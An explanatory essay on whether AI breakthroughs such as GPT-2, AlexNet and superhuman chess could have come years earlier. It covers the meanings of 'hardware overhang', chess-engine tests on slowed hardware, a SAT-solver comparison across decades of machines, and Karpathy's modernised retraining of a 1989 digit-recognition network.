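# Could AlexNet, neural translation and GPT-3 have been built years earlier?

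## What it means to say a breakthrough came late

In February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Training it took roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The blogger dynomight calculated that BlueGene/L, an IBM supercomputer at an American weapons laboratory, as it stood in late 2005, could have done that many in about six weeks. Why didn't GPT-2 appear a decade or more earlier?

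The same question arises for several other advances that looked sudden: chess programs stronger than the world champion, AlexNet (the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin), machine translation by neural networks, and GPT-2's much larger successor, GPT-3. In each case, some of the hardware and data had existed for a while. The answers matter mainly for forecasting. If powerful enough hardware often exists for ten years before anyone works out how to use it, one new idea can bring a large jump with little warning. But if breakthroughs usually come soon after the hardware they need, the price of hardware is a fair guide to what comes next.

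A neural network is a long formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, a computer runs examples through the formula, compares the output with the desired answer, adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nearly all the work is multiplying and adding decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP, the number of FLOPs in a training run is its compute, and FLOP/s measures how many a machine does per second. Since the early 2010s, most researchers have trained their networks on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first designed to draw video-game images, because a GPU does thousands of these operations at the same time.

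No training run keeps a machine at its peak speed, since chips spend part of their time idle until numbers arrive from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves:

time = compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

A run that would take 40 days at peak speed takes 160 days at a utilisation of 25%. Better methods shorten a run by reducing the compute it needs. If a new method needs 10¹⁹ FLOP for a result that used to need 10²⁰, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. For some methods, this gain is small on small machines and grows with the amount of compute. It is hard to estimate how well these scale-dependent methods would have worked on old hardware, because they lose much of their advantage there.

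### The last ingredient to arrive

A system like GPT-2 needs hardware that somebody will pay for, data to train on, software tools, and know-how, meaning the methods, settings and practical knowledge that make the thing work. Nobody can build it before the last of these has arrived:

feasible date = the latest of (hardware at a given budget, data, software, know-how)

Taken literally, the formula is uninformative, because the last piece of know-how usually comes from the inventor, shortly before the invention. A more useful measure is the earliest feasible date, which is the first date when enough hardware and data existed, at a stated budget, for someone who already had the later know-how. That person could write most of the missing software, so its absence does not make the date later, but the budget includes the wages and months needed to write it. The delay is the number of years between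 the earliest feasible date and the date when somebody built the system.

Under this definition, how late a breakthrough came depends heavily on the budget. Suppose a system needs a machine that costs $16 million in 2004, and the price halves every two years. A suitable data set appears in 2009, and somebody builds the system in 2017.

| Hardware budget | Hardware affordable | Data available | Earliest feasible date | Delay |
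|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 million | 2004 | 2009 | 2009 | 8 years |
| $1 million | 2012 | 2009 | 2012 | 5 years |
| $250,000 | 2016 | 2009 | 2016 | 1 year |

A government laboratory could have built the same invention eight years earlier, but a small university group could have built it only one year earlier. Data would have limited the richest builder, while the price of hardware would have limited the other two.

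The right budget to assume depends on who would plausibly have paid. A commenter under Andy Jones's essay *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) recalls a forecast from about 1998 in which the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that nobody would lend supercomputers to AI research until AI had proved itself. The field would therefore have to wait until a graduate student could buy enough hardware for about $1,000. The commenter thinks AlexNet proved Moravec right. If so, the existence of a $290 million machine in 2005 is only weak evidence that a breakthrough came late.

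A claim that a breakthrough came late must also specify the date of the know-how it assumes. Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, dismissed the question whether enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The reason, given in the discussion beneath his post, is that very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. Claims about lateness have the same problem, because someone with the knowledge of 2022 could have built a given system on older machines than someone with the knowledge of 2012. The natural know-how to assume is the recipe the builders actually used, and any other choice must be stated explicitly.

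### Three imagined histories

People who claim that something could have come earlier may have any of three histories in mind.

In the first imagined history, somebody sends the full recipe back in time, including the network's design, settings, code and every trick. The earliest feasible date is based on this history, which tests only hardware and data. If the recipe would have run in 2005, then the resources of 2005 were sufficient, as any claim of an overhang requires. But it doesn't show whether anyone in 2005 had a realistic chance of finding the recipe.

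Now suppose that only the news goes back. In dynomight's version, civilisation collapses, and after a thousand years people rebuild the technology of 2005. They remember nothing about language models except that 10²¹ FLOP of training on a great deal of text yields a model good enough to be useful for generating text. dynomight calls it debatable whether they would build one with the machines of 2005 or wait for those of the late 2010s, but expects that they would get there sooner than we did. dynomight compares this with the moon landing. In 1961 engineers knew the physics and everyone knew that success would be splendid, so the United States could plan a course to a distant goal. In 2000 nobody knew how to make language models better, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the result would be. The news would have removed the uncertainty about how good the result would be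 and much of the uncertainty about the cost.

If the news that a system worked would have been enough for others to build it, they had lacked the belief that it could be done, and "overhang" describes the case well. The closest thing to a real test is how quickly rivals copy a public demonstration, but it is a poor one because they usually get a published paper as well.

In the third history, funders put more people or money on the problem, and nothing is sent back in time. Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) gives reasons to doubt that this would have helped much. Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, argued that AI progress depends on a chain of rare inventions and slow experiments, each of which has to finish before the next can start. He thought ten thousand people working for one year would probably not beat a thousand people working for ten. He pointed out that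 a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970, and twenty times as many people in computer science, had brought no comparable increase in machine intelligence. That comparison is impressionistic, since machine intelligence has no unit of measurement, and he made it two years before AlexNet. But it shows that the third history can separate two causes of delay. If more money would have brought an invention forward, institutions were too unwilling to spend. Otherwise, the field was short of ideas, and no budget could have put the idle hardware to use.

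### Overhang and its rivals

The word "overhang" originally had a different meaning in this debate. The idea dates back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Hard takeoff* (2008), in which Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that computing hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that getting the theory right could produce a sudden jolt. By 2010 Sandberg was calling this a "hardware overhang" in his account of a talk based on Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). The paper argues that if software is easy, human-level AI will arrive early and gradually, because the first one will appear as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it, leaving no spare machines for further copies. If software is hard, the arrival will be late and abrupt, because hardware will keep improving for years past the necessary level, and once somebody finds the method,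 the world's computers will be able to run a great many copies at once, or much faster ones.

*Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, making the same point, that the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed. *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, defines the term in this sense, as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems exists by the time the software does.

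All of these concern *running* an AI after somebody has made the first one. Jones applied the term to the period before that, when people have been able to build transformative AI for quite some time but have not done so because nobody has realised it is possible. When someone does build it, the result is far more capable than anyone expected. In July 2020 he feared that the world was in that position, and he expected GPT-3 to set off projects a hundred times larger within months. The term has since gained other meanings. Stein-Perlman asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got several answers; he proposed, as a standard definition, that the largest training runs could quickly grow. According to a comment on the AI Impacts blog, the older sense, in which running a model is cheap, has become less common.

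The relevant claim about past breakthroughs is narrower than any of these. On the overhang interpretation, a sudden advance came from using hardware or data that had been sufficient for years. Jones's definition adds a specific cause, that nobody had realised what was possible, but hardware may go unused for other reasons.

The most obvious cause of delay is a shortage of ideas. In 2005 nobody had the transformer (the network design behind GPT-2), the Adam algorithm (a rule for adjusting a network's numbers during training) or modern tokenizers (programs that cut text into pieces for the network), all of which dynomight lists as missing inventions. The ideas may also exist without the software tools to try them, so that every group must first write its own low-level code. Even with the tools, the researchers able to use them may be working on other methods. Finally, the institutions that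 own the machines may not want to use them for this work, as with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which housed the BlueGene/L supercomputer and cared about nuclear weapons, not text.

Idle hardware is compatible with all of these explanations, but they imply different outcomes if somebody had tried. If there was an overhang, a modest effort in, say, 2008 would have produced a large jump in performance, whereas the same effort would have produced disappointing results if the real shortage was ideas.

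The explanations are also less independent than they look. dynomight accepts that inventions were missing and that the laboratory was indifferent, but argues that this does not really answer the question, since one can still ask why nobody had invented these things or built such machines for language. dynomight proposes a feedback loop in which cheaper compute let people run more experiments with more demanding models, promising results attracted more researchers and money, and these brought better ideas, which led to further results. If this is how it went, the shortage of ideas in 2010 resulted partly from a shortage of cheap hardware in 2005, and the earliest feasible date falls when the loop had barely started. The account is plausible, though dynomight supports it with a sketch of the history and no measurements.

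### Kinds of evidence

The easiest way to get evidence is to divide the compute that a later system needed by the speed of an older machine, as in the BlueGene/L calculation. People who do this tend to take peak speed for real speed. They also count only the final, successful run and leave out the failed ones from which the builders learned what to run. Prices are also uncertain. Jones put the cost per operation on the cheapest suitable hardware of 2020 at about one fortieth of the figure used in the usual estimate for GPT-3. He suspected that other bottlenecks kept anyone from reaching that price, because otherwise GPT-3 would have come much sooner.

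A re-run uses an experiment instead of a calculation. It tests newer methods under the limits of older hardware or data, or older methods on newer hardware. The result is only as good as the imitation of the old limits. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tests a modern chess program at the speeds of older computers but keeps the memory constant, which Hippke acknowledges may be unrealistic for very old machines. The calendar years it matches to those speeds may be off by up to two years. Experimenters also have hindsight about which ideas worked.

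Near misses, earlier attempts that came close with older means, show what people could do at the time. They are limited as evidence because a failure seldom has a single known cause. A network that performed poorly in the 1990s may have been too small, had too little data, or lacked a trick that nobody thought to try, and the published results are often consistent with all three explanations.

When somebody starts using hardware that has long sat idle, one would expect performance to jump above its trend, with several years' usual progress arriving at once. But a new idea on new hardware can produce the same jump, and so can spending ten times as much as the previous builder. The size of the jump also depends on how performance is measured.

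Participants can report what they tried and what stopped them, which no calculation can show. But they remember these events knowing what later succeeded, some of them stand to gain credit, and historians rarely interview the people who gave up.

Independent simultaneous discovery is the least direct kind of evidence. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. They took the list as a sign that inventions come when the surrounding culture has supplied the parts. A simple model connects this with delays. Suppose that, once an invention is feasible, the chance that somebody makes it is the same every year, and that inventors know nothing of each other. Then the average wait from feasibility to the first inventor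 equals the average wait from the first inventor to the second. A gap of a few months between the first two inventors therefore suggests a short delay, while a gap of a decade suggests a long one.

A single gap is weak evidence even if the model holds, and for AI both assumptions are doubtful. Researchers publish quickly, so the second group has often heard of the first. The yearly chance of invention also rises as hardware gets cheaper, so two groups can succeed at nearly the same time even after a long delay. And a tie doesn't show which ingredient came last. It may have been a chip, a data set or an idea that everybody had just read.

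### From factors to years

Much of this evidence comes out as a factor: the old machine was 50 times too slow, or the new method needs a hundredth of the compute. If hardware improves by a factor *g* every year, then after *t* years it has improved by *g* to the power *t*. Setting that equal to the factor and solving for *t* gives

years = ln(factor) ÷ ln(yearly hardware improvement)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At an improvement of 1.3 times a year, a factor of 10 is worth 2.303 ÷ 0.262, or 8.8 years. A doubling every two years, the pace that people commonly associate with Moore's law, is an improvement of about 1.41 times a year, and the same factor is then worth 2.303 ÷ 0.347, or 6.6 years.

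| Factor | Years at 1.3 times a year | Years at a doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 17.6 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 26.3 | 19.9 |

The slower rate makes every answer about a third longer. A twofold error in the factor itself changes the answer by only two to three years.

The rule applies to better methods as well as slow machines. LessWrong's wiki page *Computing Overhang* cites a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers on a benchmark problem in production planning. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving it. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Hardware therefore improved about 1.58 times a year, and at that rate it would have taken 23 years to match the gain from algorithms. On that one problem, someone in 1988 with the algorithms of 2003 would have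 been 23 years of hardware progress ahead.

The yearly rate has to be the rate at which hardware improves at a fixed budget. Compute in the largest training runs has grown far faster than that. Jones noted in 2020 that it was doubling every three and a half months, and that most of the growth came from rising investment. At that pace, compute grows by a factor of 100 in under two years, while better hardware alone would take 13 to 18 years.

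## Chess: a modern program on the computers of the 1990s

In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 purpose-built chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. According to the blog post *Chess*, it examined about 200 million positions a second, compared with 4.45 million for a later home PC. Hippke concluded from tests he ran in 2019 and published in 2020 that a better program would have made nearly all of that hardware unnecessary. Stockfish 8, a free program released in 2016, reached Kasparov's level at the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor introduced in 1994.

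Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, where only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. A player rated *d* points above the opponent should score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, an average of

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player's expected score is 64% with a lead of 100 Elo points, 76% with 200 and 91% with 400. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts an average club player at around 1,500, national-level players above 2,000 and grandmasters above 2,500. Kasparov was rated about 2,850 in 1997. The delay is unusually easy to measure in chess because few other fields of AI have a scale that covers both humans and programs and goes back several decades.

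### Slowing Stockfish down

A classical chess program looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches with a formula its programmers wrote. Each position it examines is a node. A slower computer searches fewer nodes in the same time, so a fast computer can imitate it by stopping the search early. Hippke varied the number of nodes Stockfish 8 could search and had it play 10,000 simulated matches against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs.

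To date the results, he used old benchmarks to match node counts to MIPS (millions of processor instructions per second), and a list of processors to find the approximate year for each MIPS value. Stockfish's rating was about 3,400 Elo at 2019 speeds and fell to Kasparov's 2,850 at 68 MIPS, slightly less than the 70 MIPS of a 486 processor.

That is only three years before Deep Blue, but the 486 was a home computer, and the programs of the time did not reach Kasparov's level on home computers until about 2005. Stockfish was ahead of them by slightly more than ten years at most, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. So the delay was roughly a decade on a home-computer budget. Kasparov's level must have been reachable even earlier on Deep Blue's budget, but Hippke did not try to find out when.

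In 2021 he repeated the experiment with fuller documentation, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He started Stockfish 8 at 17.5 million nodes per move, where its rating was 3,302, then repeatedly halved the number of nodes and measured how far the rating fell each time. In the discussion he added figures from another experiment, with the 2013 program Houdini 3, whose starting rating of 3,200 he had to guess.

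| Nodes per move (approx.) | Stockfish 8 | Houdini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 3,268 | 3,200 |
| 1 million | 3,205 | 3,028 |
| 270,000 | 3,030 | 2,779 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 2,487 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 2,100 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 1,583 |

Stockfish needs about 85,000 nodes per move to match Kasparov, and Houdini needs about 370,000. The choice between these two strong modern programs changes the answer by a factor of four, or about four years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years. There is some independent support for the Stockfish figure. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* describes a tournament against Fruit 2.2.1, an older program rated 2,830 on a list calibrated with games against humans. Stockfish 13 could beat it with fewer than 100,000 nodes per move.

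The calendar is much shakier than the node counts. In the follow-up Hippke dropped MIPS and collected direct measurements of Stockfish's speed on old processors. This moved the date for Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997, against about 2006 for real PC programs. But a date also depends on how long the program may think, and 1997 fits his measurements only if it spends about one second on a move. Kasparov and Deep Blue had about three minutes. Hippke's node counts and speeds imply these ratings for different thinking times:

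| Processor | Nodes per second | 1 second per move | 22.5 seconds | 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386, 33 MHz (1989) | 1,000 | below 1,900 | 2,550 | 3,000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) | 6,200 | 2,100 | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz (1999) | 127,000 | 2,950 | 3,250 | above 3,300 |

At tournament pace, a 386 from 1989 would already have been enough, and the gap to real PC programs would be about seventeen years. That figure is uncertain, since Hippke warns that his match of speeds to years may be off by a factor of a few for the older machines. Still, allowing tournament thinking time moves the date earlier, so an estimate of ten years looks more cautious than inflated.

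### Why the gap closes on slow machines

Hippke's original graph shows the modern program's advantage shrinking towards the era of the 386. His explanation is that a very slow machine can't do much with any algorithm. The first halving of Stockfish's search lowers its rating by only 14 points, but the last lowers it by 335.

The arithmetic of tree search explains part of this. Katja Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites an estimate that a chess program needs six times the speed to look one move deeper. Suppose a better program needs only three times the speed because it discards more bad moves. Its advantage doubles with each extra move of depth, reaching a factor of 16 after four moves and 1,024 after ten. Deep search requires a fast machine, so better pruning (discarding branches without examining them) gives a larger compute-equivalent gain on faster machines. In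 this sense, better pruning is a scale-dependent method.

Some pruning tricks were also too risky on old machines. The chess programmers who post as bob and Don argued about such cases in a 2010 forum thread, *harware vs software advances*. One of bob's examples is null-move pruning, in which the program lets the opponent move twice in a row and abandons the line if its own position is still good. To save time, the program checks this with a shallower search, which is three levels shallower in the version bob mentions. With the five-level searches of 1990, the check would have almost no depth left.

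The two men disagreed about how much faster hardware had become since 1995. bob compared his program Crafty on a 1995 Pentium with Crafty on a recent eight-core machine and got a factor of about 1,000. Don ran one unchanged program on both generations, using a single core, and got a factor of 100. bob gave hardware part of the credit for any idea that had been impractical on older machines.

### Christiano's two matches

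In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished the effects of better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate these effects, and proposed two matches between an old program and a new one.

In one match, the old program runs on the hardware of its own day, and the experimenter measures how little compute the new program needs to beat it. This isolates absolute improvement at the task programmers had optimised the old program for. In the other, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter measures how much compute the old program needs to catch up. This combines absolute improvement with adaptation to large machines. If the new program needed 1% of the old hardware's compute, and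 the old program needed 10,000 times the modern hardware's compute, absolute improvement would be a factor of 100 and adaptation would account for the remaining factor of 100.

The match on old hardware is the relevant one for the question of delay, because it combines later know-how with the machines people had at the time. Hippke's original experiment is close to this match. The match on new hardware tests whether people could have reached the later result without new ideas, just by buying more compute.

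In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, on a modern computer against Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. This result can't show how much stronger Stockfish is, because estimating a rating difference requires at least a few draws.

Hippke therefore compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. Over those eight years, processors costing less than $1,000 became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. The old version needed 32 times the compute to match the new one, an increase that would take about 13 years at that rate of hardware progress. The eightfold speed-up closed 189 points of the gap between the versions. The whole gap was 379 points on a rating list with many programs, but 631 in Stockfish's tests against its own earlier versions, a method that exaggerates differences. Hippke concluded that compute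 explained 30 to 50% of the progress and algorithms 50 to 70%. He tested only fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

Christiano later reported a comparison, based on Hippke's graphs, between Stockfish 8 and Fritz, the winner of the 1995 computer championship. Modern software would have won that championship with about a fiftieth of Fritz's compute, a gain equal to 11 to 15 years of hardware progress at the rates used earlier. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware had contributed more than software at the 1995 level of play. Software had contributed more at the 2015 level, because almost no amount of compute would have brought the old program up to it.

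The historical record alone is a poor guide to how much hardware contributed to progress in chess, because programs and computers improved over the same years. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) follows chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that compute explains 88% of the variation in their strength, with 242 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. Part of this apparent effect of compute is the effect of better programs.

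### The same test on logic problems

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) carried out both halves of such a comparison in another field in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for a way to set each variable to true or false that makes the whole formula true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or not B)" is true when exactly one of A and B is. If no values work, the solver must prove that none do. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip and software designs, using formulas with many thousands of variables.

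Fichte and colleagues ran three old solvers and three new ones on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon computer from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
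| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New software on the old machine solved 94 problems on average, compared with 80 for old software on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues call this a slight advantage for software. The two groups tie at 124 if one counts every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Hardware had the advantage in a separate comparison using solvers written by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, where an older method with preprocessing solved 45 problems on the new machine and a newer method solved 31 on the old machine.

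Old software on the old machine solved an average of 53 problems. New software alone added 41 and new hardware alone added 27, but both together added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Much of the benefit of the newer methods appeared only on the newer machine.

The three modern solvers also ranked in opposite orders on the two machines. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, was the best on modern hardware but the worst of the three on the Pentium, where it solved only four more problems than a program from 1996. The researchers suspect that one cause is strong tuning towards modern hardware. Glucose did best of the three on the Pentium, so it would have been the best choice in 1999. An experiment that tests only the current best program may therefore underestimate what old machines could do.

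### What the old machines could not have supplied

Hippke's first experiment gave Stockfish 1 GB of memory, which he concedes was almost unheard of on a 486. Chess programs use most of their memory to store positions they have already examined, in a table that saves them from examining those positions again. Christiano wanted the memory matched to the old machine as well. Hippke thought a correction would shorten the gap by less than a year, and later estimated the effect of table size at a few Elo points. That is plausible at these speeds, because Stockfish stores a position in about ten bytes and the 85,000 positions it examines for one move fill less than a megabyte.

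A more serious problem is that Stockfish became so good through testing that requires a lot of computing power. Its developers test each change by having the new version play thousands of fast games against the old one on Fishtest, a network of computers set up for the purpose. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses the number of Fishtest tests per day as its measure of research effort. Suppose one change takes 10,000 games of a minute each. One core of a good 2021 processor plays them in a week, but a 75 MHz Pentium would need about 14 years to search as many positions. Developers in 1995 could have played shorter games or used more machines, but they still could not have tested changes at anything like the same rate.

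Part of the know-how in Stockfish came from work on later hardware, so people in the mid-1990s could have run the program but could hardly have developed it. Christiano had asked experimenters to exclude knowledge that took more compute than the old program's users had available, or at least to measure its influence. Stored openings and endgames are easy to leave out, as Hippke did in his later tests, but nobody has removed the tuning. The reliance on later hardware weakens the inference that people at the time overlooked something within their reach, though it doesn't change the earliest feasible date, which assumes that somebody hands over the finished recipe. The same doubt arises for language models, whose methods also took a great deal of compute to discover.

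The problem is worse for programs with neural networks. Leela Chess Zero learned chess by playing against itself, which took far more compute than playing a game does. Even once trained, it needs about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Hippke found that it lost strength faster on slow processors. In 2020, Stockfish added a small network for scoring positions. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, this network did not help below about 700 nodes per move. In very long searches, Stockfish needed only a sixteenth of the nodes to reach the same strength with the network, although each node took about twice as long.

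On the other hand, nobody adapted Stockfish 8 to the old processors. Hippke guesses that running it unchanged makes it a few times slower than it could be, a loss that a programmer of the period could have avoided. This has the opposite effect to the tuning, and nobody has measured either effect.

The gap did not lead to a sudden advance, whatever its exact size. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the rating of the best PC program rose steadily from 1984 to 2018. The one notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary progress, and according to Grace it occurred partly because the testers switched to faster computers. Chess programmers found improvements a few rating points at a time, so the unused capacity of older machines never came into use all at once.

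## Digit recognition: a 1989 network improved with the knowledge of 2022

A modern chess program can run on an old computer almost unchanged, but a neural network first has to learn from examples. The equivalent test is therefore to retrain an old network with newer methods, keeping its size and data roughly the same. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did this in *Deep Neural Nets* (2022) with a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, and cut its errors by about 60%.

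### The network of 1989

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from American zip codes. They had 9,298 digits from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. They shrank each digit to a grey image of 16 by 16 pixels, trained the network on 7,291 of them and kept 2,007 for testing. In earlier work, the group had chosen the weights in the first layers by hand, but this network learned all of its weights from examples. Karpathy believes this was the first practical use of a neural network trained end to end.

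The network was convolutional, meaning it slid small detectors over the image and applied the same numbers at every position. A detector that finds a useful stroke in one corner is likely to be useful in the others too. This sharing left only about 9,760 numbers (parameters) to learn, although processing one image took about 64,000 multiplications. After 23 passes through the training images, which took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, the network got 102 test digits wrong, or 5.0%.

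Learning from an image takes about three times as much arithmetic as classifying it, so the 167,693 presentations in the 1989 run took only about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, at roughly 250,000 a second. Karpathy's laptop did the same work in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster. That is a speedup of only 1.27 times a year over 33 years, partly because such a small network, trained on one image at a time, leaves most of a modern chip idle. Karpathy thought reorganising the training to suit a GPU would probably make it another 100 times faster, which would raise the yearly rate to 1.46.

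### One change at a time

Karpathy first rebuilt the network as faithfully as he could. The 1989 paper omits some details, including how certain layers connect. He also could not find the original images, so he approximated them with digits from MNIST, a larger collection that the same Bell Laboratories group assembled later. Then he added newer methods one at a time, keeping each change as he added the next.

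| Version | Passes | Training errors (of 7,291) | Test errors (of 2,007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 23 | 10 | 102 |
| Karpathy's reproduction | 23 | 45 | 82 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 23 | 0 | 87 |
| AdamW | 23 | 0 | 72 |
| Shifted copies of the images | 60 | 123 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLU | 80 | 106 | 32 |

The first change was to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The original network had ten outputs, one per digit, and aimed for +1 on the correct one and −1 on the rest. Its loss was the average squared distance from those targets. A function called tanh squeezed each output *y* into the range from −1 to 1, and this weakens every correction by a factor of 1 − *y*². At an output of 0.99 the factor is 0.02, so an output that is confidently wrong hardly moves. Cross-entropy turns the ten raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and then uses

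loss = −ln(probability given to the correct digit)

The loss is 0.1 when the network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when it gives a probability of 0.01. The correction stays large while the answer is badly wrong. With this loss, the network learned every training image perfectly but did slightly worse on the test. It had overfitted, memorising its training examples without getting better at new ones.

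AdamW changes how training adjusts the parameters. Plain gradient descent changes each one by the slope of the loss times a common step size. The Adam algorithm divides a running average of each parameter's recent slopes by their typical size, so each parameter gets a step suited to it. AdamW also shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, which is called weight decay. Weight decay discourages overfitting, so Karpathy could not say how much of the improvement from 87 errors to 72 came from the better steps. The 1989 group had used its own refined update rule, which he left out because the group did not think it sped up learning much.

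The biggest gain came from data augmentation, which makes extra training examples by altering the existing ones. Karpathy shifted images by up to one pixel horizontally or vertically, so the network rarely received the same image twice. The network then made more errors on the training images but far fewer on the test images. He also raised the number of passes through the training data from 23 to 60, but the extra passes brought no substantial gain without the shifts.

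Dropout sets a random selection of the values inside a network to zero at each training step, so that no part can depend too heavily on any other. Karpathy applied it to a quarter of the values entering the largest layer. Tanh runs from −1 to 1, so a zero doesn't mean "off", and he replaced it with ReLU, a simpler function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU without dropout made little difference. AlexNet also used both methods.

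A count of 80 errors can vary by about nine in either direction by chance, so the difference between 82 and 87 means little. The fall from 82 to 32 is far too large to be due to chance. Karpathy chose his changes by looking at the test errors, which biases the final count downward, but he made so few changes that the bias is probably a handful of errors. The contribution of each method is less certain because he tried them in only one order.

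Augmentation, the change that removed 29 of the 50 errors, was in use at the same laboratory within six years, so not all of the gain depended on 33 years of research. Karpathy wondered whether augmentation was a more recent idea, since the 1989 paper does not mention it. But in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, from 1995, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues were already training on copies of digits that they had shifted, scaled, rotated and skewed.

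The better recipe would have been practical in 1989. Karpathy estimates that training would have taken almost twelve days instead of three, and the finished network would have read digits as fast as before. Finding the recipe would have taken longer. Karpathy could test an idea in minutes on his laptop, but at the 1989 workstation's speed, his five runs in the table would have taken 27 days for 209 passes over the training data, not counting the ideas that failed.

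### Seven times more data

Karpathy then took 50,000 training images from MNIST, about seven times as many as before, and compared the old methods with the new ones.

| Test errors (of 2,007) | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Methods of 2022 | 32 | 24 |

More data removed about a third of the errors with the old methods and a quarter with the new ones. Better methods removed more than half with either amount of data, so on this task the later know-how reduced errors more than a sevenfold increase in data did. Separately, more data and better methods removed 28 and 50 errors, but together they removed only 58. Their gains overlap because shifted copies, dropout and weight decay all reduce overfitting, as more examples do. In the experiment on logic problems by Fichte and colleagues, by contrast, new software and new hardware together achieved about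 twice the sum of their separate gains.

Researchers at the time already knew that data mattered. Martin and Pittman (1989), in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, found that the number of connections in a network had surprisingly little effect on how well it handled new characters, and suggested that a large, representative training sample might be the most important factor. LeCun and colleagues recalled in 1995 that as their systems improved, they had soon found themselves "starved for training data". They still needed someone to collect and label the digits, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later did. MNIST is a rearrangement of its collection.

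Karpathy's experiment with more data also used more compute, although he described adding data as an inexpensive way to improve the 1989 system, apart from the cost of labelling. His run with the old methods made 100 passes over the 50,000 images, about 30 times as many image presentations as the original training, and would have taken about 89 days on the Sun workstation. Fewer passes might have been enough.

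### Limits of the workstation

After these changes Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He tried shrinking a vision transformer, a newer design for images, to the same size, but it could not match the convolutional network. He judged that many other inventions matter only in much larger networks, where they mainly keep training stable. His examples were residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network. These are scale-dependent methods, in the terms used for chess. Karpathy concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to go further.

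Researchers from that period give a similar account. LeNet 5, the Bell Laboratories network of 1995, had about 60,000 parameters and took 20 days to train on a workstation of that year. According to LeCun and colleagues, they had not even considered a network that complex five years earlier, because it would have needed several months of training and more data than existed. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) called the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware".

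The months of training that ruled out larger networks were calculated for a workstation, but the group had access to faster hardware. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, a companion paper by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), describes running a similar network, once trained, on an AT&T signal-processing chip plugged into a PC. The chip had a peak speed of 12.5 million multiply-and-add steps a second and classified more than 30 digits a second, which used about a quarter of that peak. At that rate it could have done the arithmetic of the original three-day training run in about three hours, and that of the 89-day run in under four days. These times are rough back-calculations. Somebody would also have had to write training software for the chip, and training needs more memory than classifying does. Still, the idea was plausible, since by 1995 the group had trained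 one of its networks on MUSIC, a supercomputer built from an array of signal processors.
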